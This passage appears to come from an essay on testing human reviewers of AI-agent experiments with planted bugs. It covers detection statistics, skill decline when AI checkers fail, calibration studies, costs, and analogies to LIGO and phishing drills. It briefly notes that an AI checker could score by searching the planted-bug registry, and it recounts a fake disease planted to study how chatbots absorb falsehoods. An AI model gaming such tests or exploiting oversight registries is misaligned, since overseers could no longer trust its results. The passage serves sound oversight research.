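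Organisers who can plant only a few errors should favour the kinds that the automated monitors miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Looking for an overly broad conclusion drawn from a correct calculation may therefore be a better use of a reviewer's time than looking for a flipped sign.

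### Reviewing without the AI checker

Most reviewers of AI-run experiments will have an AI checker, and a good score with the checker doesn't show how well they would find errors if it failed. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the checker, on new cases each time, and comparing the squared d′ from the two conditions.

They use squares because independent evidence adds up that way. If two reviewers each have a d′ of 1.5 and make unrelated mistakes, combining their evidence gives a d′ of about 2.1 instead of 3, since their random errors only partly cancel out. The squares do add up: 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5, which is 2.12². In Gan and Gan's illustration, people report 5% of sound items under both conditions:

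| | Hit rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Contribution of the checker | | | 6.25 |

The organiser should also run the checker alone on the same cases. If its evidence is independent of the reviewers' and they use all of it, its d′² should be 6.25 too. If the checker scores 6.25 alone but reviewers using it detect only 84% of errors, their d′² is about 7.0 instead of 8.96. The reviewers may be deferring to the checker when their own judgment is better, or the checker may be finding mostly errors they would have found anyway. If the checker gives only a pass or fail, the missing detail also causes some of the shortfall.

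A better checker can leave people less able to cope without it. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that pays for practice only to the extent that the reduction in missed errors is worth the cost. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation detected 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With the strongest, detection fell from 99.3% to 21.5% because the organisation had stopped paying for practice. These simulated figures depend on the assumptions chosen for the model. The organisation recovered fairly quickly, and after ten periods of retraining the gap between the two cases had shrunk to 6 points.

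There is some evidence of such a decline in medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at several centres. After doctors started using AI to find growths called adenomas, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

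Testing people without AI may be harder in research than in colonoscopy. In Queen and colleagues' study, the four reviewers who had only a paper and code found almost nothing in an hour. If everyone scores near zero, a test can't show whether skill has declined. Organisers can avoid this by using shorter cases or allowing ordinary search tools while removing the AI checker. They should then describe the result as skill at that smaller task, because finding a bug in one script is much easier than finding it in a project of ten thousand lines.

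### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation that plans to retrain its reviewers when the checker fails must still get through the weeks before the training works. Gan and Gan show how to calculate the skill its reviewers need at the start of that period.

The first step is to estimate how fast reviewers' skill fades. In one illustration, reviewers have a d′² of 2.71 and people without special training have a d′² of 0.25, so the difference of 2.46 measures the reviewers' own skill. If that difference falls to 2.21 after three months with little unaided practice, the reviewers have kept about 90% of their skill.

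Suppose that the organisation keeps 90% of its skill each period, and that new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. If the organisation starts with exactly the skill it needs, counted as 1, its skill will fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the three periods before the training helps. To still have 1 in the third period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. If it needs a skill of 2.46 to detect half of all errors, it must start with about 3.37, which is enough to detect about 60% of errors at the same false-alarm rate of 5% on the day the checker fails.

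Measuring the decline takes more data than most organisations would expect. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so a reviewer who scores 1.645 could plausibly have a true d′ between about 1.15 and 2.13. Most of that uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because a 5% false-alarm rate produces only about five false alarms. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16.

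The standard error of d′² is about 0.8, more than three times the loss of 0.25 in the example. An organisation would need about 160 reviewers, each tested twice, for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. If it waited four periods, the loss would grow to about 0.85 and 14 reviewers would be enough. This assumes that everyone loses skill at the same rate and gets little practice between tests. A yearly test is therefore more informative than a quarterly one, but the organisation would learn of a problem later.

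Besides maintaining more reviewer skill, an organisation can protect itself by accepting more false alarms, postponing decisions or using a second checker. In the illustration, the reviewers who detect 50% of errors without their checker would detect 78.9% if they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%. For research, postponing is often the least disruptive choice, since an experiment's result can usually wait a week.

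The calculation assumes that the organisation knows the checker has failed. Gan and Gan recommend retesting the checker regularly on cases from current work, because it can stop working without anyone noticing when agents start a new kind of experiment. Squaring d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which doesn't seem to be true in baggage screening. The scores cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

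### Confidence before the answer

The organiser can also use planted bugs to measure reviewers' calibration by asking how confident they are before revealing the answer. The organiser could ask, "If this experiment contains an error that changes its conclusion, how likely is it that you found it?" Reviewers should answer this after every review, so that the question doesn't reveal which reviews are tests.

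The organiser then compares the answers with the results for planted bugs. Suppose a team gave answers of 80% or more, averaging 88%, in 40 reviews of experiments with a planted bug, and found 22 of the bugs. Their hit rate was 55%, so they were overconfident by 33 percentage points. The organiser should also check whether the team found more bugs when it was more confident. Someone who always answers 55% and finds 55% of the bugs is perfectly calibrated on average, but their answers can't be used to choose which experiments need a second look.

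People who oversee AI agents seem poorly calibrated. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with basic to advanced knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

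Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so their confidence was almost useless as a warning that a defect remained.

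After that round, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. In the second round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 and 4.09). They made extra checks in about 91% of the silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that telling people about their misses helps them oversee agents, but everyone got the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

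People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was not informative, because some people give higher ratings than others. An organiser could therefore ask reviewers whether they checked an experiment more or less thoroughly than usual, and send the experiments they checked less thoroughly to another reviewer.

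The study also gives reason to doubt that occasional planted bugs keep people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If planted bugs have an equally brief effect, a reviewer who meets one every three or four weeks will be no more alert than usual in most reviews. Such bugs could still teach the reviewer what to look for.

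A new tool can make reviewers more confident without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that chose its review software by asking reviewers how they felt about it would have been misled. Testing reviewers with planted errors would have shown that the interface did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

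Organisers also need to record what reviewers do when they have doubts. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable planted errors. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

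Yet the experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI judgement without changing their own. But the experts had scored each video before they saw the AI's score, so anyone who noticed that the AI was wrong had good reason to keep their own rating. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards the planted error.

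An AI agent's experimental result usually stands unless someone objects. A drill should therefore ask reviewers both whether they suspect an error and whether they would approve the result, query it or stop others from using it.

### After a miss

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. Some of these responses are much more disruptive than others, and a single miss is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer is tired in 20% of reviews, and misses 50% of planted bugs when tired and 30% when rested. After one miss, the chance that the reviewer was tired rises only from 20% to 29%. If the reviewer was either tired or rested all day, misses in three reviews that day raise it to 54%. One miss is enough to suggest a break, which causes little disruption, but not to order retraining, especially as a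 reviewer who finds 60% of the 14 bugs planted each year will miss five or six of them.

A single miss is useful because the organiser can find out how it happened. As in Manzey and colleagues' simulator experiment, the organiser first asks what the reviewer opened, what they ran and what they expected to see.

In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent wrote code to calculate how much a member owed, but the code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect. The last column of the table adds a plausible but untested remedy for each kind of miss.

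| Where the checking stopped | Unresolved defects | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic check | 6 | Ask for at least one check of the reviewer's own |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Practise listing what could make this particular result wrong |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Practise with more kinds of bug |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Write down the expected result before running the check |
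| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Practise repairs, or pass the problem to someone else |

In more than half of the failures, reviewers ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Telling these reviewers to be more careful may only lead them to run more checks of the same kind.

The organiser then shows the reviewer the bug and the evidence that would have exposed it, ideally on the same day. A few weeks later the reviewer should get a different bug of the same kind, since finding the same one again would only test memory. If most reviewers miss a kind of bug, the organisation should first look for a shared cause, such as a missing log or a misleading summary from the AI checker. The organisation may be able to replace the human check with an automatic one.

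Decisions about retraining should depend on results from the longer test with clean cases. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements from the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a period of supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs rather than on a number of hours. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Reviewers of AI-run experiments would therefore run and analyse some experiments themselves, as well as reviewing them.

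### A trial of drills

Nobody knows whether drills would keep these reviewers skilled, but a trial could test this. Gan and Gan propose introducing an AI checker to teams in random order and repeatedly testing everyone without it, to see whether working with the checker makes people worse at finding errors on their own. They also suggest randomising training separately to see whether it prevents any decline.

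A trial of drills could start with 40 teams of five reviewers who all use the same checker. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get planted bugs in their live work, with immediate feedback. The others would spend the same time on extra ordinary reviews, so any difference would come from the planted bugs and feedback, not from more reviewing. Everyone would take an unaided test at the start, after six months and after a year, each time with 40 faulty and 40 clean cases they had not seen before.

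With 200 reviewers, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in d′. That is the difference between finding 50% and 62% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The calculation assumes that true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across reviewers and is slightly correlated within teams (a correlation of 0.1). Few companies have 200 such reviewers, so several companies would have to take part.

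The faulty cases should include kinds of bug used in the drills, kinds not used in them, and archived errors that agents made naturally. If reviewers improved only on the drilled kinds, that would match the narrow benefit that psychologists found in letter searches. The clean cases would show whether the drills had only made reviewers more suspicious. If both groups kept their skill for the whole year, the organisations could skip the drills, at least for reviewers who do this much ordinary work.

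Counting the natural errors that reviewers miss in live work would be an even better test, but it is barely feasible. The 200 reviewers would complete 96,000 reviews in a year. Thoroughly rechecking 2% of them would require experts to redo 1,920 experiments. If 1% of those contained a serious natural error, there would be only about 19 errors to compare between the two groups. The archive of natural errors is therefore the most practical way to test whether skill at finding planted bugs carries over to the errors that agents make.

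## What the drills cost and how they can do harm

For a team of 20 reviewers, planting bugs in 3% of live reviews might take about 2,400 hours of staff time a year. The organisation could instead use those hours to have a second person recheck real experiments, so the drills have to achieve something that extra checking would not. The drills also carry risks that are hard to quantify. A planted bug may end up in a real result, and people who feel tricked may stop cooperating.

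### A yearly budget for 20 reviewers

Every input in this budget is hypothetical. The team does 9,600 reviews a year, each taking three hours. It plants 72 bugs and sends each one to four reviewers, so 288 of the reviews contain a planted bug. The drills make reviewers more willing to report problems, so they wrongly flag 7% of the 9,312 ordinary experiments instead of 5%.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly total |
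|---|---|---|
| Building and verifying bugs | 72 bugs, 10 hours each | 720 hours |
| Reviewing experiments with planted bugs | 288 reviews, 3 hours each | 864 hours |
| Debriefing | 288 conversations, half an hour each for two people | 288 hours |
| Investigating extra false alarms | 186 alarms, 2 hours each | 372 hours |
| Keeping records and removing bugs | 72 bugs, 2 hours each | 144 hours |
| All staff time | 2,388 hours at $100 | $238,800 |
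| Computing for reruns | 72 bugs, 3 runs each at $200 | $43,200 |
| Total | | $282,000 |

The drill costs about $980 each time a reviewer gets a planted bug, or $3,900 for each bug built. An organiser who budgeted only for building the bugs would leave out more than two-thirds of the hours.

The estimate for false alarms is the least certain. If the false-alarm rate rose by five percentage points instead of two, investigating the extra alarms would take 931 hours, more than any other item. If it didn't rise at all, the total would fall to about 2,000 hours.

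Computing is a minor cost at $200 a run, but training a large model can cost thousands of dollars or more. Organisers would be tempted to plant bugs only in cheap experiments, leaving reviewers with no practice on the expensive ones, where a missed error wastes the most money.

The budget also leaves out the work of setting up the programme. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees as it chose a supplier of simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals send to steal passwords or install harmful software. Choosing the supplier and preparing for the launch took at least 1,794.5 staff hours, worth about €54,000 in wages, before the company had paid for the product or tested most of its employees. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt during a trial run because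 employees' reports and questions overwhelmed the service desk.

### Drills or more second reviews

In the same 2,388 hours, the organisation could do 796 second reviews, enough to recheck 8.5% of the ordinary experiments. Suppose 93 of the ordinary experiments (1%) each contain a serious natural error, and the first reviewers find 60% of these errors and miss 37. If the organisation chose experiments to recheck at random, the second reviewers would receive about three of the 37 experiments with missed errors and find the error in about two.

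To do as well, the drills would have to raise the hit rate for natural errors from 60% to just over 62%. That is a small increase, but nobody has shown that drills can produce it in these reviewers. Chen and Howe found no clear advantage for catch trials over a second reader in simulated breast screening.

Second reviews find more errors if the organisation can guess where the errors are. If it rechecked experiments that were three times as likely as average to contain a missed error, the second reviewers would find about six missed errors, and the drills would need a hit rate of about 66% to match them. The reviewers' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked could help the organisation choose these experiments. But two reviewers often miss the same errors, which would reduce the benefit.

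Second reviews would reveal little about how many errors the team misses, though. The 796 rechecked experiments would contain only about eight natural errors, and both reviewers would find about three of them, far too few for a capture–recapture estimate. Planting errors is therefore most useful when an organisation needs to know its miss rate and doesn't. If it already knows that reviewers miss too many errors, it may do better to pay for more checking.

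### Planted errors that escape

*GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted signal that nearly passed for a discovery about 19 years later. The team was using modern software to reanalyse old data from LIGO, a pair of US observatories that detect gravitational waves. LIGO's staff sometimes test the equipment by moving a mirror as a passing wave would. The team had excluded the tests on the public list and searched LIGO's internal records for others. They still found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007, a signal so clear that noise would imitate it only about once in a billion years. They eventually learned from the recorded commands to one detector's mirror that the signal was a test nobody had put on the list.

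Planted bugs in AI research could spread much faster, because agents read earlier reports and build on them. In the email experiment, a planted leak makes an archive of old emails seem to improve accuracy by 4.7 points. If the faulty report stays in the results folder, an agent may add the archive to the training data of every later model, and a researcher may quote the accuracy of 82.7% in a paper. Deleting the report afterwards would not correct the models or the paper.

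Errors planted in public are even harder to withdraw. In 2024, a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania to study how AI models absorb information. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Futurism reports that chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers then cited the preprints as genuine in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

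Even careful removal by hand is not reliable enough. The team of 20 gets 288 faulty copies a year. If staff successfully remove each one 99% of the time, the chance that at least one escapes during the year is 94%. At 99.9% it is still 25%. An organiser therefore needs several safeguards, in this order:

1. **A sealed registry.** Before a faulty copy enters the queue, the organiser records the changed lines, the original code, the location of every copy and the date of removal. Reviewers and AI agents can't open the registry. The software also stores a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would change if anyone edited the entry later.
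2. **Disclosure before use.** Nobody may put a result into a paper, a decision or a new training run until someone has checked it against the registry.
3. **Automatic removal.** At a fixed time, software replaces every faulty copy with the verified run, whether or not the reviewer has found the bug.
4. **A check that removal worked.** Someone else searches reports, drafts, training data and agents' saved notes for the faulty files and for telltale figures such as 82.7%. If a later experiment has used one, the team reruns it.

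If removal fails once in 100 times and the final check catches nine out of ten failures, one copy in 1,000 gets past both. The safeguards should also cover summaries and charts made from a faulty run, which have different fingerprints from the original files.

LIGO's best-known test shows how the first two safeguards work. Its analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add signals to the data and record them in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared. The analysts knew it might be a test but treated it as real, asked other observatories to look for an afterglow, and wrote a paper. According to LIGO, they voted unanimously in March 2011 that the evidence was good enough to announce, and opened the envelope just afterwards. The signal was fake, so they did not submit the paper.

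Participants in the exercise, writing in Nautilus, recall working on the data for six months. The planted signal was also faulty, because its creators had used old software with an outdated model and a sign error. As a result, analysts placed the source in the wrong part of the sky and mistook a neutron star for a black hole. If the organisers had scored the analysts against the intended answer without checking the signal, they would have blamed the analysts for errors in the signal.

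### Lessons from simulated phishing

Simulated phishing is the best-studied case of an employer testing its staff by deception. Two large randomised trials examined the usual method, in which an employee who falls for a fake email immediately sees a training page. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT, and *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied a US hospital system.

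| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Length | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake emails | 8 per person | 1 per person per month |
| Training after a mistake | One kind of page, or none | Four kinds of page, or none |
| What counted as a failure | A dangerous action, such as entering a password | Clicking on the link |
| Difference with training | About 1 percentage point more failures | 1.7 percentage points fewer failures |

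In the first trial, employees in the training group took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the untrained group. Lain and colleagues suspect that the training page made people feel protected. In a later survey, which only 151 employees completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

The small benefit in the second trial is easier to explain. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Employees who completed an interactive page had 19% lower odds of failing again than those who got one but did not complete it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who completed an ordinary page did no better than those who left it.

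These results are discouraging for brief feedback after a mistake, but they don't show whether the fake emails themselves make people more careful, because employees without training got the same emails. The results also apply less directly to people whose main job is finding errors, since their feedback might be a half-hour conversation about a missed bug rather than a web page they close after a few seconds.

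Another result from the first trial supports changing the work itself before training the people who do it. Employees who saw no warning above the fake emails took 2,994 dangerous actions. Those who saw a short warning took 998, and those who saw a detailed one took 893. The real effect of warnings may be smaller than this, because the company put them only on its fake emails, and employees could have learned that a warning meant a test.

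Evidence on resentment is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the chance to test themselves, but the people who volunteered may have minded least. Other studies in their review found stress, fatigue and less confidence in one's own ability. CREST, a research centre on security threats, argues that secret campaigns make employees feel watched and see the security team as an enemy. The content of a test matters too. The company in the first trial cancelled a fake message from its chief executive because it caused so much confusion.

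The strongest case for continuing such tests is that one employee's report can protect everyone else. In the first trial, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate for 15 months, and about a tenth of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if criminals targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the message. In the last five months, employees also reported emails from 252 real campaigns, which comprised 28,830 emails. Without regular tests, a company would not know how quickly employees' reports arrive, and neither research team could have discovered that the training had so little effect.

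It is less certain that the tests cause people to report real threats. The company also gave its reporting button to 6,300 employees outside the experiment, who reported about 0.6 emails each. Participants reported about 0.2 each, not counting the fake ones. Lain and colleagues don't explain how the company chose the other employees, so the two groups may have differed, but the comparison provides no evidence that fake emails increase the reporting of real ones.

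Telling employees that their reports were correct seemed to encourage more reports. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers included in the group without praise people who were eligible for it but had reported only harmless emails. Those people had probably sent few reports, which would have lowered that group's average.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent four patches, or proposed changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The patches were intended to be flawed, to test whether reviewers would notice. The researchers used false names and did not ask the maintainers' permission. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated, and one of the researchers confirmed its findings in a statement that quoted its report in full (Lu (2021), in *Statement from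 UMN Computer Science & Engineering*).

The maintainers rejected three of the patches. They accepted the fourth because it was correct; the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. One reviewer had spent time teaching an apparent beginner how to improve a patch that its author knew was bad. The board wrote that this waste of a volunteer's effort was especially hurtful coming from an educational institution.

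The study became public in November. The university's ethics board seems to have exempted it in December, months after the patches had gone out. In April 2021, the same university sent more poor patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, assumed the deception had resumed and asked the community to stop accepting the university's work. More than 80 developers helped recheck the university's earlier contributions, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission", in a letter reproduced in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*.

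So four patches led reviewers to recheck 435. They judged 349 of these correct, had to remove or replace 39, and found 25 faulty ones that other developers had already dealt with. Ordinary review had therefore let through more than 60 faulty patches, nearly all of them honest mistakes. The board still concluded that the review process had worked as intended, because it had stopped every invalid patch in the study. There were only three of those, and catching all three is compatible with a hit rate as low as 44%.

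Readers of the Linux news site LWN debated whether the study was any worse than a phishing test at work. One argued in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that senior managers approve a workplace test and that employees have usually agreed to terms that allow monitoring. Linux maintainers had agreed to no such terms and had no manager in common with the researchers. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission, told maintainers to expect tests during the coming year, and given one trusted maintainer a list of the patches, without revealing to the others which patches to suspect.

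### Gaming the tests

Even reviewers who accept a programme may find ways to score well without getting better at their work. They can memorise bugs that organisers reuse, or warn colleagues about new ones. Organisers can check for warnings by giving each bug to four reviewers in a random order and comparing the hit rates of the first and last reviewers to see it. With 72 bugs, they would probably notice a rise from 60% among the first reviewers to 80% among the last, but not a rise to 65%. Giving each bug to all 20 reviewers would reduce the number of bugs to build from 72 to about 15, but one reviewer who mentioned a bug could then spoil the other 19 reviewers' results.

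Whether using an AI checker is cheating depends on the drill. A reviewer who always uses a checker should use it in live drills too, because the score is meant to represent ordinary work. Using one secretly in an unaided test is cheating, and organisers can prevent it by supplying a computer without access to AI tools. They should also ensure that a checker can't search the registry or compare the faulty run with the verified version, because it could find every planted bug that way but no natural ones.

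Some reviewers may notice a real error, assume it is a test, and do nothing about it. The slides in LIGO (2017) include a joke about a tired scientist who decides that an exciting signal is probably fake and goes to bed. They also describe a benefit of the tests, which is that the possibility of a fake gave people who hoped for a discovery a reason to doubt it. Organisers can keep this benefit and avoid the danger by requiring reviewers to follow the normal procedure for every suspected error until someone has checked the registry. Reviewers can separately note that they suspect a test, which helps organisers find artifacts.

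### Punishing people for bad luck

The hospital trial shows how easily an employer could blame people for being sent a difficult test. A fake request about their Outlook password fooled 1.8% of employees into clicking, but 30.8% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, 25.9% of employees failed at least twice. If everyone had received the eight most widely used emails and been equally likely to fall for any given one, about 25% would still have failed at least twice.

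A rule that punished people after two failures would therefore have singled out about as many employees even if everyone had been equally gullible. Higher numbers of failures are more informative, since 3.5% of employees failed at least four times, compared with less than 1% expected by chance.

Scores from 14 planted bugs a year are far too unreliable for decisions about individual reviewers, and one reviewer may happen to get the hardest bugs. Punishing reviewers for low scores would also give them a reason to flag everything, hide their doubts in the debriefing, or share answers. In the phishing trials, the hospital system assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and the company in the other trial promised the researchers that it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance.

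### Consent that keeps the test informative

LIGO's analysts agreed to be tested without knowing whether there would be no fake signals, one or several. An organisation could offer its reviewers similar terms:

- Planted bugs will appear in live work throughout the year, in about 3% of reviews. Reviewers will not know which reviews or what kind of bug.
- The organiser will reveal each bug on the day the reviewer finishes the review.
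- The reviewer and a coach will see individual results. Managers will see only the team's total, and will base decisions about retraining on the longer separate test.
- No test will use false news about pay, holidays, jobs or anyone's health.
- A named person outside the team can open the registry, stop a drill and hear complaints.

A random draw should decide whether each review contains a planted bug. If the organiser promised exactly one a month, reviewers could relax once they had found it. With a 3% chance in every review, finding one planted bug doesn't change the chance of another in the next review. Most reviewers would get between 7 and 22 planted bugs a year, so they could not work out how many remained.

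Employees may feel unable to refuse the drills, but if weaker reviewers tend to drop out, as they did in the BMJ project, the team's hit rate will look too high. An organiser can reduce both problems by letting reviewers decline individual scoring, but still sending them planted bugs and counting their results only towards the team's total.

People outside the team haven't agreed to take part in the drills. If a reviewer might write to a customer, an outside author or a volunteer maintainer about a suspected error, the organiser has to get that person's consent first or intercept the message.
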